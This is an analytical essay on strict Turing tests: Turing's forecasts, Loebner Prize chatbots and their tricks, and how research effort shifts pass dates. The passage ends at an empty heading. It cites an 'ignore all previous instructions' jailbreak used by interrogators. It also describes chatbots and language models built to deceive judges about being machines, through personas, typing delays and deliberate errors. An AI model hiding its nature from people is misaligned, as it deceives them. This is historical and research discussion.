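# When machines will pass a strict Turing test, and how far research effort changes the date

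## What makes a Turing test strict

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a person exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and has to say which one is the machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, and people have been forecasting when a machine will pass it ever since. Their forecasts are hard to compare because the test has never had a single set of rules. A program might pass after five minutes of small talk with a student but fail after an hour with a professional developer of such programs. Each forecast date therefore applies only to a particular version of the test. The date may also depend on whether anyone is trying to pass the test itself or only working on AI in general.

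### The game of 1950 and the jury of 1952

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a party game. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, questions both, and at the end says which is the man. Everyone types so that voices don't reveal the answer. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. Claiming to be the real woman doesn't help her, since the man can type the same words. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

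Some readers have concluded that the machine must pretend to be a woman. Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely, since further on in the paper Turing gives the other part to a man. On his reading the man-and-woman game serves for scoring: it supplies the error rate that the machine has to match. Most later experimenters have dropped it and simply set a machine against a human. Copeland's word for that human is the *foil*, and the foil's job is to help the interrogator get the answer right. (Other writers call the foil a witness or a confederate, and the interrogator a judge.)

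The machine may do anything to mislead the interrogator. In one of Turing's example exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the hidden player waits thirty seconds and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing allowed the interrogator to ask anything and the machine to use all sorts of tricks, as Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

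That discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), also describes a second version of the game, in which a jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one hidden partner at a time. Each jury has to judge quite a number of times, and the partner is sometimes a man, because otherwise the jurors could answer "machine" every time without considering the replies. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. This is a *two-party* test, while the 1950 game, in which the interrogator questions a human and a machine together, is a *three-party* test.

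### What makes a version easy or hard

A three-party Turing test, in which the interrogator knows that exactly one of two partners is human, is harder for the machine than a two-party test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gives two reasons. First, a credulous interrogator in a two-party test can call everybody human, so the machine succeeds without doing anything clever, whereas a general leaning towards one verdict doesn't help the machine in a three-party test. Second, the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person instead of a vague idea of how people write, so the machine has to seem more human than that person.

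A strict test needs a human foil who tries to be recognized as human. A foil who is bored, or who answers like a robot as a joke, makes it easier for the machine to pass. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) report in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that players of the online game "Human or Not?" sometimes imitated chatbots on purpose. Foils are also easier to recognize as human when they share something with the interrogator. Undergraduates in Jones and Bergen's experiment picked out the human more often than paid online workers did, possibly because two students at the same university can ask each other about campus lunch spots.

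Turing wanted "average" interrogators who were not experts on machines. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) points out that he did not say how many. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) concedes that choosing laypeople makes the test somewhat easier for the machine, and explains the choice as a light-hearted challenge to critics who were sure of human superiority. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing expected experts to explain away any intelligence whose workings they could predict, and he wanted the moment of passing to mark a change in public opinion. These are decent reasons if the test is about how people will come to talk about machines, but weaker ones if it is about whether anybody can tell the difference, because an expert knows which questions are likely to expose a machine. How much better an expert would do is unclear. Jones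 and Bergen found that interrogators' self-reported knowledge of language models did not consistently predict their accuracy, but they did not specifically recruit specialists and suggest doing so.

What interrogators do with their time may count for as much as who they are. Left to themselves, Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators were those who said something bizarre to see what would happen, or who tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators thought of this, and perhaps those few were also the sharpest, so the tactic shouldn't get credit for the whole difference. An *adversarial* test expects all interrogators to probe in this way. The definition in Manifold's *AGI When?*, a question on a play-money prediction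 market, requires the judges to try in good faith to unmask the machine and the human foils to try in good faith to show that they are human.

The length of the test is the most disputed choice. Jones and Bergen treat five minutes as Turing's suggestion. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing mentioned five minutes only in his forecast and set no duration in the rules of the game. Five minutes allows very little typing. The median game in Jones and Bergen's experiment had eight messages, and the interrogator was holding two conversations at once. A longer test gives the interrogator time to drop an unproductive line of questioning and start another, or to return to something the partner claimed half an hour earlier. The machine has to stay consistent throughout. A fixed limit also lets the machine use up the time by giving long answers, a trick that Temtsin and colleagues call "stealing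 time".

When Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, interrogators facing a computer took about 14 minutes on average. Their accuracy did not vary significantly with the length of the game. This is weak evidence that extra time makes no difference, because interrogators stopped once they had made up their minds, and the longer games were presumably the harder ones. The comparison also doesn't show how a five-minute limit would have affected the same interrogators.

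Turing kept the game to text to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, and he saw little point in making a thinking machine look human. Some later versions allow other media. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first general AI system, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a test whose participants can also send images and audio files. An interrogator could ask for a photograph of the partner's desk or a hummed tune, so the machine would have to interpret and produce images and audio as well as text. This makes the test harder, but partly for reasons Turing wanted to exclude. A machine could fail because its voice sounded odd, even if nothing was wrong with its reasoning.

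The pass mark is also disputed. Turing forecast that an interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right, and some organisers therefore pass a machine if it fools 30%. Temtsin and colleagues reject that reading, arguing that Turing was predicting how well machines would do by a certain date, not defining success. Most recent experimenters use 50%, the result of blind guessing. On Copeland's reading, the mark is the rate of error in the man-and-woman game, which could be above or below 50% depending on how well men play it. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing how often judges identify the AI with how often they mistake a human for one. The choice of mark can change the result, since a machine that fools 35% of interrogators passes under the 30% rule but fails under the 50% rule.

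Forecasters have given dates for versions of the test that differ in most of these respects. The two-hour versions come from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and from two Metaculus questions. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. The Metaculus questions are the one on general AI and *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022).

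| Version | Length | Interrogators | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast, 1950 | 5 minutes | Average people | Right at most 70% of the time |
| Survey of AI experts, 2009 | 1 hour | – | – |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours per interview | Three, chosen by a committee | Two of three fooled, plus a ranking against the foils |
| Metaculus question on general AI | 2 hours | Told to ask difficult questions | "Reliably" passes |
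| Metaculus question on a long, informed, adversarial test | At least 2 hours | Experts on current AI, trying to unmask it | – |

### Counting the verdicts

Jones and Bergen define a machine's *win rate* as the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Blind guessing gives 50%. A measured win rate is only an estimate, though, and luck moves it about. If the true rate is p and the experimenters run n independent games, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is

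√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.5 and ten games, the standard error is √(0.25/10), or about 16 percentage points. With 254 games, the number Jones and Bergen analysed for their most successful machine, it is about 3 points. The usual 95% margin is about twice as wide, at 31 points either way for ten games and 6 points for 254. Because the error is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many games.

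Small experiments are better at showing that a machine is bad than at showing that it is good. Temtsin and colleagues discuss one with ten games, in which interrogators spotted the machine nine times. People who were guessing would do that well about once in 93 attempts, so even ten games provided good evidence against the machine. If the machine had won two games instead of one, however, the experimenters could have reported that it was "not significantly worse than chance", because guessing produces two wins or fewer 5.5% of the time, just over the customary 5% threshold. With 254 games, the machine would need a win rate of about 45% to earn the same description. A pass mark of this form is flawed because it gets easier to meet as the number of games falls.

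The bet's small panel of three judges is a related weakness. A machine that can fool 30% of judges would fool at least two of the three in about 22% of trials, if the judges err independently. The machine must also pass a ranking against the foils, but the same three judges do the ranking.

The "no better than guessing" standard has another problem, which more games will not fix. If interrogators guess because they are bored, confused or short of time, even a terrible program will win about 50% of its games. A 50% win rate may therefore mean that the machine is good or that the experiment is bad. Experimenters can check by including a program that ought to lose. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and it won 23% of its games. This shows that their interrogators were not just guessing and could detect a large difference between a program and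 a person, but not whether they could have detected a small one.

A win rate clearly above 50% does not need this control, because indifferent guessing cannot produce it. Oddly, such a rate implies that the interrogators perceived some difference between the machine and the human and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### What a forecast refers to

"A machine will pass the Turing test by 2029" could mean that a machine will exist that would pass if tested, that a machine will pass a strict test that somebody holds, or that a body with some authority will declare that a machine has passed. Manifold has questions about all three. Traders on *AGI When?* bet on the year in which a capable system exists. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* counts only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet. *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets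 version* resolves to the model named in an official declaration that the test is solved.

The date a machine becomes able to pass and the date it is declared to have passed could be years apart. One trial under the bet's rules takes 24 hours of interviews, which somebody has to organise and pay for. A capable machine might therefore go untested for some time, and a forecaster who expects the capability in one year may consistently expect the declaration much later. Looser wording narrows the gap. For example, under Manifold's *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test*, a demonstration on a "sufficiently similar" test counts.

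People can also declare a pass too early. In 2014 the organisers of a commemorative event applied the 30% rule and announced that a chatbot had passed. The Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* credited the chatbot's creators with something no one had achieved before, but the foundation's own bet stayed open.

When any of these events happens depends in part on what researchers are trying to do. *Directed effort* is research or engineering meant to pass the test or to imitate human conversation. *General effort* is research and spending on AI for other purposes, which may make passing the test possible as a by-product. Jones and Bergen's experiment involved both. Technology companies had built the large language models as general products. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue it, then tuned to answer people. The experimenters tried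 five sets of instructions on seven models and kept the best, a *persona prompt* that told the model to write like an introverted young person who uses slang. They also delayed each message by around 0.3 seconds per character, as if someone were typing it. This was a tiny amount of work compared with building the models, but without the persona prompt the same models did not reliably pass.

General AI research gives machines abilities, and much of the work aimed at passing the test goes into hiding them. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* reports that programs in the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test contest, needed simulated typing errors to fool the judges. In Jones and Bergen's games, not knowing something was among the most reliable signs that a partner was human. Progress in AI could therefore make an undisguised machine easier to catch. Turing's hidden player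 already dealt with this difficulty by pausing for thirty seconds and getting a digit wrong.

The test's rules determine how much a system can gain from being disguised as a human. The LessWrong proposal would admit only standard systems that haven't been tuned for the test, so the date would depend almost entirely on general research effort. Turing's rules permit every trick, so a small team with a good disguise could bring the date forward.

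## Turing's forecasts of 1950 and 1952

In the 1950 paper that introduced the game, Turing wrote that he believed people would be able to program a computer to play it well in about fifty years. The computer would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, and an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted, more loosely, that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anybody to object. Less than two years later, he said on the radio that a machine would need at least a hundred years.

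### How a prediction became a pass mark

Interrogators would still correctly identify the machine that Turing forecast for 2000 70% of the time, much more often than by guessing. Whether it would pass by the standard of the man-and-woman game is unclear, because Turing gave no figure for how often interrogators would catch the man. A machine caught in 70% of games would pass if the man were caught in 75%, but fail if he were caught in only 60%.

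The paper's layout also suggests that Turing never meant the 70% as a rule. He sets out the game in the first section and gives the forecast in the sixth, which is mostly about objections, introducing it as a statement of his own beliefs. He later admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments for them, and writes that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment.

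The forecast is easily confused with a scoring rule because it supplies the time limit and threshold that any contest organizer needs. Proudfoot (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test*, observes that several accounts read it this way. Similarly, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, a lecture on research goals, treated fooling the interrogator 30% of the time as the mark to reach.

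*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) changes Turing's forecast twice. It first describes his 30% chance of interrogator error as a "30% pass rate" by the year 2000. A few pages later, it drops the percentage and cites Turing for "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", which it gives as an example of a dated prediction.

The 30% figure is appropriate for judging how good a forecaster Turing was. The way to check is to run five-minute games with average interrogators and see whether they err at least 30% of the time.

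### Sixty workers for fifty years

Turing gave rough reasons for his storage figure. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that the brain used most of its capacity to retain visual impressions and very little for the higher types of thinking. He therefore said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10⁹ binary digits, at least against a blind man. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹.

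The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits, so Turing was asking for roughly 6,000 times as much. But he considered 10⁷ binary digits practicable already, and he thought machines probably needn't get any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming."

He then estimated how much programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day himself, and he concluded that about sixty workers, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job. The multiplication is

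60 workers × 1,000 digits a day × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

which is just enough to fill the store. (He must mean binary digits, or the two sides wouldn't match.) The total is 3,000 person-years of work without weekends. At 250 working days a year, the job would need about eighty people.

It is tempting to read this as the basis for the date, but Turing's reasoning runs the other way. He took the fifty years as given and worked out how many people would be needed. He could just as well have picked twenty-five years and 120 workers. More generally, if S is the number of digits to write, r the number that one person writes in a day, and n the number of workers, the job takes

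T = S / (365 × r × n) years

On this model, the date depends entirely on directed effort. Doubling the workforce would halve the wait, and six hundred people would finish in five years.

Turing's model, in which sixty workers each write a thousand digits of program a day, is too simple, and he knew it. He added the condition that nothing went into the waste-paper basket, but programmers always discard some of their work. He did not mention two other problems. Sixty people writing parts of one enormous program have to make the parts fit together, and this work grows with the size of the team. More seriously, they have to know what to write. Turing wrote a thousand digits a day on problems he knew how to program, but nobody in 1950 could have specified a program for holding a conversation, and adding workers would not have changed that.

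### The child machine

Turing said of his own estimate that "some more expeditious method seems desirable." He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If that is right, programmers only have to supply the mechanism, and the program can learn the rest through teaching.

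The work then has two parts: writing the child program, which Turing hoped would be easy, and educating it, which he assumed would take about as much work as educating a human child. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix.

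Turing also considered how to teach the machine. Rewards would make it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. But he recognized that a pupil taught only in this way receives at most one binary digit of information from each reward or punishment. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. For a machine with a large store, conveying 10⁹ binary digits at one signal a second, day and night, would take almost 32 years. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give the machine orders and facts.

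Turing reported that he had tried to teach one such machine a few things, but that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. In his introduction to the paper, Copeland thinks this refers to earlier experiments with a machine that existed only on paper.

Teaching a child machine would take much less labour than writing the program by hand, which is a huge job but one that people can divide among themselves. However, more of the teaching work has to happen in sequence. If an education took sixteen years, roughly as long as a person's, only three rounds of design, teaching and redesign would fit into Turing's fifty years, however many people worked on them. A larger budget would pay for more child machines in each round, which would improve the chance that one of them learned well, but it wouldn't make the rounds shorter. Money would help a great deal if the machines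 learned faster than children, but Turing gave no estimate of how fast they would learn.

One can at least calculate how long the sixty workers would take, because the size of their job is fixed in advance, but nobody can say how many designs an experimenter has to try before finding one that learns English. So the child machine probably brings the date forward but makes it much harder to predict. Turing was convinced that the earlier date was worth the uncertainty. In his radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) called education essential for producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time.

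Work on a child machine is also not really directed at the imitation game. A machine that can learn whatever a teacher shows it would be useful for many things, and Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. He also expected a taught machine to make human-looking mistakes without special coaching, because learned processes are never completely certain, and these mistakes would help disguise it. Somebody has to add such mistakes to a hand-written program on purpose.

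### "At least 100 years"

On 10 January 1952, the BBC recorded *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum that Newman brought up a game with "no questions barred", and Turing answered that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. That put the date at 2052 or later, whereas his 1950 forecast was for about 2000.

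One explanation, held by Copeland and Proudfoot, is that he was talking about a harder test. They call it a myth that Turing predicted a pass around the beginning of this century. On their reading, he expected a machine in 2000 that could fool a minority of people for five minutes, and a machine after 2052 that could hold its own in the full game, so the two statements are consistent. Other accounts make him sound more optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, for example, reports that he thought computers would do well in the game before too long.

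The 1952 test was not obviously much harder, however. The 1950 game already allowed questions on almost any subject, including sonnets and chess problems, and the "considerable proportion" of the jury that the machine had to fool in 1952 could easily mean something like 30%. The remaining difference is that Turing mentioned a limit of five minutes in 1950 and no limit in 1952. Proudfoot also holds that Turing's test rules out the trick questions computer scientists use to unmask chatbots. If Newman's phrase allowed those questions, the 1952 test was harder.

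A difference in interrogators does not explain the gap between the two forecasts. The 1950 interrogator is "average", and Temtsin and colleagues point out that the 1952 jurors "should not be expert" about machines either. Jurors might be harder to fool if they pooled their suspicions, but Turing set the pass mark as a proportion of the jury, so he seems to have expected them to disagree.

He may have changed his mind. Archibald Clow, a BBC producer who met him in 1950, reported that Turing didn't seem keen to talk along the lines of his paper, and suspected that an unfavourable reaction to it had made him "excessively cautious". This is one man's guess, made well before the discussion of January 1952, so it is weak evidence of what Turing thought by then. Still, the figure of a hundred years was probably deliberate, since the speakers were reading prepared remarks and Turing had made more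 changes to the script than anyone else.

Turing's opponents may also have influenced his forecasts. In a doctoral thesis, Goncalves (2020) argues that Turing's versions of the test grew out of a dispute with the physicist Douglas Hartree, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and Jefferson, who debated him in 1952. If Turing adapted the test to each argument, he may not have kept its dates consistent.

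A longer conversation and a higher standard of success probably account for part of the gap between Turing's 1950 and 1952 forecasts, and greater caution may account for some of the rest. Anyone who cites Turing for a date should therefore give both dates and the conditions for each.

### What had come true by 2000

Computers had the storage Turing forecast by about the date he gave. According to *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009), personal computers with 128 megabytes of main memory, or about 10⁹ binary digits, became common around the end of the millennium. His forecast required less progress than occurred. Storage had to grow 6,000-fold in fifty years, which takes between twelve and thirteen doublings, or about one every four years, whereas Gray estimated in 1999 that the computing performance available for a given price had doubled every year since 1985.

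LLaMA-3.1-405B, a language model that met the 50% mark in a later experiment with fifteen-minute games, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure of 10⁹. A much smaller program might also meet the mark, but the comparison suggests that Turing was too optimistic about the storage needed as well as about the programming.

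The programs Turing forecast did not arrive. Gray judged in 1999 that computer science was still "some distance from passing the Turing Test", and French (2000) wrote of the "immense difficulties that still lie ahead" in *The Turing Test*, a review of the test's first fifty years. A lack of labour does not explain this well. Gray guessed that the computer industry alone was paying about 2,500 people to do long-term research, who could have put in Turing's 3,000 person-years in about fourteen months. They were working on other things, but they probably would not have known what to write anyway.

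Measured identification rates are slightly more favourable to Turing's forecast. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* reports that the record in 2009 belonged to a chatbot called Elbot, which had convinced 3 of 12 interrogators (25%) that it was human. One more would have taken it past the 30% that Turing forecast. But with only twelve interrogators, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%, so the true rate could be well below or well above 30%. Elbot's result was also the best among many programs, and the best of many small samples tends to overstate the true rate.

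Five-minute games can make a simple program look better than it is. ELIZA scored 23% in Jones and Bergen's experiment, only seven points short of Turing's figure for 2000. Fluent chatbots were common by the time of the experiment, so the interrogators may have expected a machine to write better than ELIZA did, and people in 2000 might not have been fooled as often. Still, Turing's first forecast set a low standard, and programmers could get near it with tricks, without solving the problem he thought would take sixty people fifty years.

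Turing's 1952 forecast is still open. He said it would be "at least" 100 years before a machine succeeded with no questions barred, so success before 2052 would prove him wrong, but a later date, even 2150, would be consistent with his forecast.

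## The Loebner Prize, a contest aimed at the test itself

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for programs that try to pass as human in typed conversation. Hugh Loebner founded it in 1990, and it ran from 1991 to 2019, making it the longest trial of directed effort at the Turing test. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), the organisers were "confident" in 1991 that a system would pass within 10 to 20 years, or between 2001 and 2011. No program had won either of the prizes for passing by the last contest in 2019.

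### Seven minutes on one subject

The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991, after a committee had spent almost two years planning it. The committee included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Willard Quine and ELIZA's programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum. Its members realized early on that no program had a chance in an unrestricted test, so they limited each hidden partner to one subject, which the contestants picked. They also told the judges to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee found the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, and all were members of the public with no special knowledge of computer science.

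The judges ranked their conversation partners from least to most human and marked where they thought the machines ended and the humans began. The program with the best average rank won $1,500. Faulty equipment reduced the number of human foils from four to two, and the organisers cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about 7 to suit press deadlines.

Both foils ranked above all six programs on average, but five of the ten judges classified the winning program as human. Its programmer, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its subject. Across all six programs, the judges mistook a machine for a human in 8 of 60 verdicts, or 13%. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was a referee that day, thinks the missing foils might explain one or two of the eight. The judges knew that at least two partners were human. Since only two were, any judge who mistook a foil for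 a machine also had to mistake a machine for a human. Three judges misclassified one of the foils, a woman whose subject was Shakespeare. One judge thought no human would know that much about him.

The organisers lifted the restriction on subjects in 1995. The programs then did considerably worse, according to *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997). But that year's judges also all worked in the computer industry, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. Loebner (2003) called the old restriction "horrible" in *Letters*, a reply to critics in the magazine Salon. The games also varied in length over the years, from 5 to 25 minutes.

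Each year the best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, even if it performed poorly. Loebner also offered two larger prizes, which nobody ever won. The $25,000 silver prize required a program to fool half the judges in a three-party test, and some forecasters later made it a condition in their questions about general AI. The $100,000 gold prize was for a test that went beyond text. Temtsin and colleagues describe it as requiring a robot body, but Loebner (2001), in *Re*, a message about the test, wrote that he had argued for robotics, "got nowhere" and settled for audio and visual input. Hutchens, an entrant, complained that even this was far beyond the technology of the time and removed the main incentive for entering.

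The silver prize was much easier than a strict test, since a program had to pass as human for at most 25 minutes. Even so, the contest's winners did not come close to earning it. In 2001 the judges gave the two humans 24 and 19 points and the best of seven programs 14. In 2008 the chatbot Elbot fooled 3 of 12 interrogators but would have needed to fool six to meet the silver standard.

### Stored replies and good excuses

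Weintraub's PC Therapist won four of the first five contests. He sold the program commercially and didn't publish its design, but Hutchens concluded from the transcripts that it was probably a descendant of ELIZA. Such a program searches the judge's message for a keyword and prints a stored reply for that word. If it finds none, it swaps the pronouns in the message and returns it as a question. When a judge called PC Therapist a sexist pig, it asked why the judge needed to tell it that. Swapping pronouns requires no understanding of the sentence and goes wrong easily. In 1991 PC Therapist turned a judge's "aren't you" into "aren't i".

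"Whimsical conversation" was a clever choice because it made such mistakes look deliberate. Shieber calls this trick "PARRY's finesse", after a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists could not tell PARRY's transcripts from those of real patients, probably because paranoid patients also give evasive or irrelevant answers. After the 1991 contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the rules allowed neither.

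Hutchens built his own entry, HeX, in February 1996 to show that something was wrong with a contest that a month's work could win. It won that year. He had studied the transcripts of earlier contests and found that programs gave themselves away most often by repeating themselves word for word. HeX tried several methods in turn:

1. It looked for a stored reply that matched the judge's keywords and that it had not used yet.
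2. If it found none, it checked for common tricks, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. It then tried a sentence from a random text generator, which it printed only if the sentence contained enough of the judge's keywords.
4. Failing that, it fitted the judge's own words into one of hundreds of templates, so that "What is a glooble?" became "I don't know what a glooble is".
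5. As a last resort, it accused the judge of bad grammar or something similar.

The text generator chose each word according to the two words before it. If those were u and v, the probability that the next word was w was

P(w | u, v) = (number of times "u v w" occurs in the training text) / (number of times "u v" occurs)

Two words of context are enough to make neighbouring words fit together, but not to keep a sentence on its subject, let alone a conversation. Hutchens entered the generator separately as a joke and predicted that it would come last.

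CONVERSE, the 1997 winner, relied more on keeping the initiative. According to Wilks and Catizone's *Human-Computer Conversation*, their team had a hunch that a program with plenty to say would leave the judge less time to ask awkward questions. The program played Catherine, a 26-year-old magazine editor. It had scripts on about 80 topics and ended its turns with a question whenever possible. In the sample Wilks and Catizone published, Catherine brought up a news story about a visit to the White House, and the judge spent the next ten minutes giving his opinions of Bill Clinton, taking seven turns without asking a question.

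### The cleaner who couldn't say where he worked

Thomas Whalen's program TIPS won in 1994, when each conversation was still limited to a fixed subject, and lost in 1995, when any subject was allowed. For the 1995 contest, Whalen had the program pose as a barely literate cleaner who worked nights, so that judges would not expect him to know about books, newspapers or evening television. The cleaner's boss suspected him of stealing a radio, and Whalen stored answers about this story in the hope that judges would ask about it.

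In a transcript that Hutchens reproduces, the cleaner starts well. He says he has felt sick all week because he is about to lose his job. The judge asks whether he is taking Pepto, a stomach medicine, and the cleaner protests that he has never stolen anything. The word "taking" presumably triggered a reply about theft. By luck, the reply suits an anxious man, and the conversation continues. The judge then asks whether he is a cleaner, and he replies with an insult.

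The judge wants to discuss the insult, but Whalen had apparently stored nothing for that. The program answers the next three messages with "I don't know", "Huh?" and "Beats me". The judge gives up and asks where he does his cleaning, and then whose office he cleans. The program fails to understand either question, though both are ordinary ways of asking for information it has stored. It gives that information only when the judge asks "where do you work?", answering that he works at a university and naming the building he mostly cleans.

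An author can prepare for the questions that most people ask first, but the number of possible follow-ups grows too fast to write replies to them all. As a rough model, suppose the program has a suitable reply to a fraction q of the judge's questions, and that each question is independent of the others. It then gets through k questions without a mistake with probability

q^k

If q is 0.9, the program has a 59% chance of getting through five questions but only a 0.2% chance of getting through sixty. In a two-hour test with one question a minute, it would need q = 0.994 for a 50% chance of passing. The model leaves out that judges forgive some mistakes, which raises the program's chances, and that a judge who notices a mistake usually pursues it, which lowers them.

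CONVERSE's 80 scripts might have filled several hours if the judge had followed Catherine's lead. But Whalen found that the 1995 judges preferred their own topics and were reluctant to take up those the program offered. Interrogators trying to expose a machine have even less reason to follow its lead.

### Springs or airfoils

Shieber thought the contest was bound to reward tricks of this kind. In his view, a technology prize works if its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond what people can already do. His example is the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, established by the industrialist Henry Kremer in 1959 and won in 1977. The winning team needed great ingenuity but no new basic science.

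For contrast, he imagines a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, awarded every year for the greatest height. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. His rivals have a year until the next, too little time to invent the airfoil, so they build bigger springs. After twenty-five years the committee's head announces that flight has made little progress. (Robert Epstein, who organised the 1991 contest, had concluded from it that there had been "little progress" since ELIZA.) Meanwhile, people studying anatomy and the flight of birds have learned things that will eventually matter but would not help them win the prize.

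The second Loebner contest, in December 1992, had three programs, down from six, and Weintraub won again with the same approach.

If Shieber is right that the necessary research produces no advantage in the contest until it is nearly complete, forecasters cannot estimate the date of a pass from yearly scores. He expected many small results in AI and linguistics to lead one day to a dramatic demonstration, at a time nobody could predict. Progress appeared to stagnate in the last contests, where one program, Mitsuku, won five of the final seven. Six years after the final contest, Jones and Bergen reported a language model that won most of its five-minute games.

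Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that the yearly award was meant to allow long-term work, because contestants could take their time and know that there would still be a prize when they finished. He considered primitive winners useful because they encouraged others to enter. He also defended the springs, suggesting that an early effort to fly with them might have improved the suspension of coaches like the mail coach that Mozart complained had hurt his backside.

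The point about springs is fair, since research often produces useful results in unexpected places. The point about time is weaker. Contestants were free to work for ten years before entering, but the prize gave them little financial reason to. A few thousand dollars is decent pay for a month of work but negligible for a decade of it, and HeX showed that a month could be enough to win.

### A goal that some thought harmful

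Shieber accepted Turing's test but objected to holding a contest so early. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford argued that AI researchers should give up the test as a goal altogether, because it would lead them to build "an artificial con artist" instead of an artificial intelligence. They cited a Loebner winner programmed to mistype a word occasionally, then backspace and correct it at human speed.

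They also argued that the test cannot measure partial progress. A player who is unconvincing in 10% of what he says will almost always lose, so a research team could make large improvements without getting better results. This is somewhat overstated, because win rates and the Loebner rankings do distinguish bad programs from worse ones. But a better disguise can improve those scores as easily as better understanding can.

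Another of their objections is that judges learn to recognize machines, which affects the date of a pass. When ELIZA was new, some people found its conversation quite human, but by the 1990s judges could identify a machine at the first hint of ELIZA's style. The public learns what to look for from each generation of programs, so a program good enough to pass in one year may fail a few years later.

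Hayes and Ford compared the test to making an aeroplane that observers would mistake for a bird. They argued that engineers made rapid progress in flight once they stopped copying birds and worked separately on problems such as lift and stability. They concluded that a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless". That conclusion has aged badly, since companies now sell conversational programs to a very large number of people. But customers mostly want help from these programs, which would be less helpful if they hid their abilities in order to pass as human.

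The prize had academic defenders too. Wilks and Catizone credited it with getting researchers to work on programs that perform robustly. Academic systems of the 1970s could reason about toy blocks or the assembly of a water pump, but they had vocabularies of a few dozen words and might fail if one word was out of place. Their designers never let the public talk to them freely, whereas a Loebner entrant had to handle whatever a stranger typed. Wilks and Catizone were not neutral, since they had helped to build a winner, but they were right that most academic systems would have failed such a test within a minute. The contest also gave people practice in running Turing tests and exposed problems that few theorists had probably considered, such as a human foil being taken for a machine because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

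### Eugene Goostman

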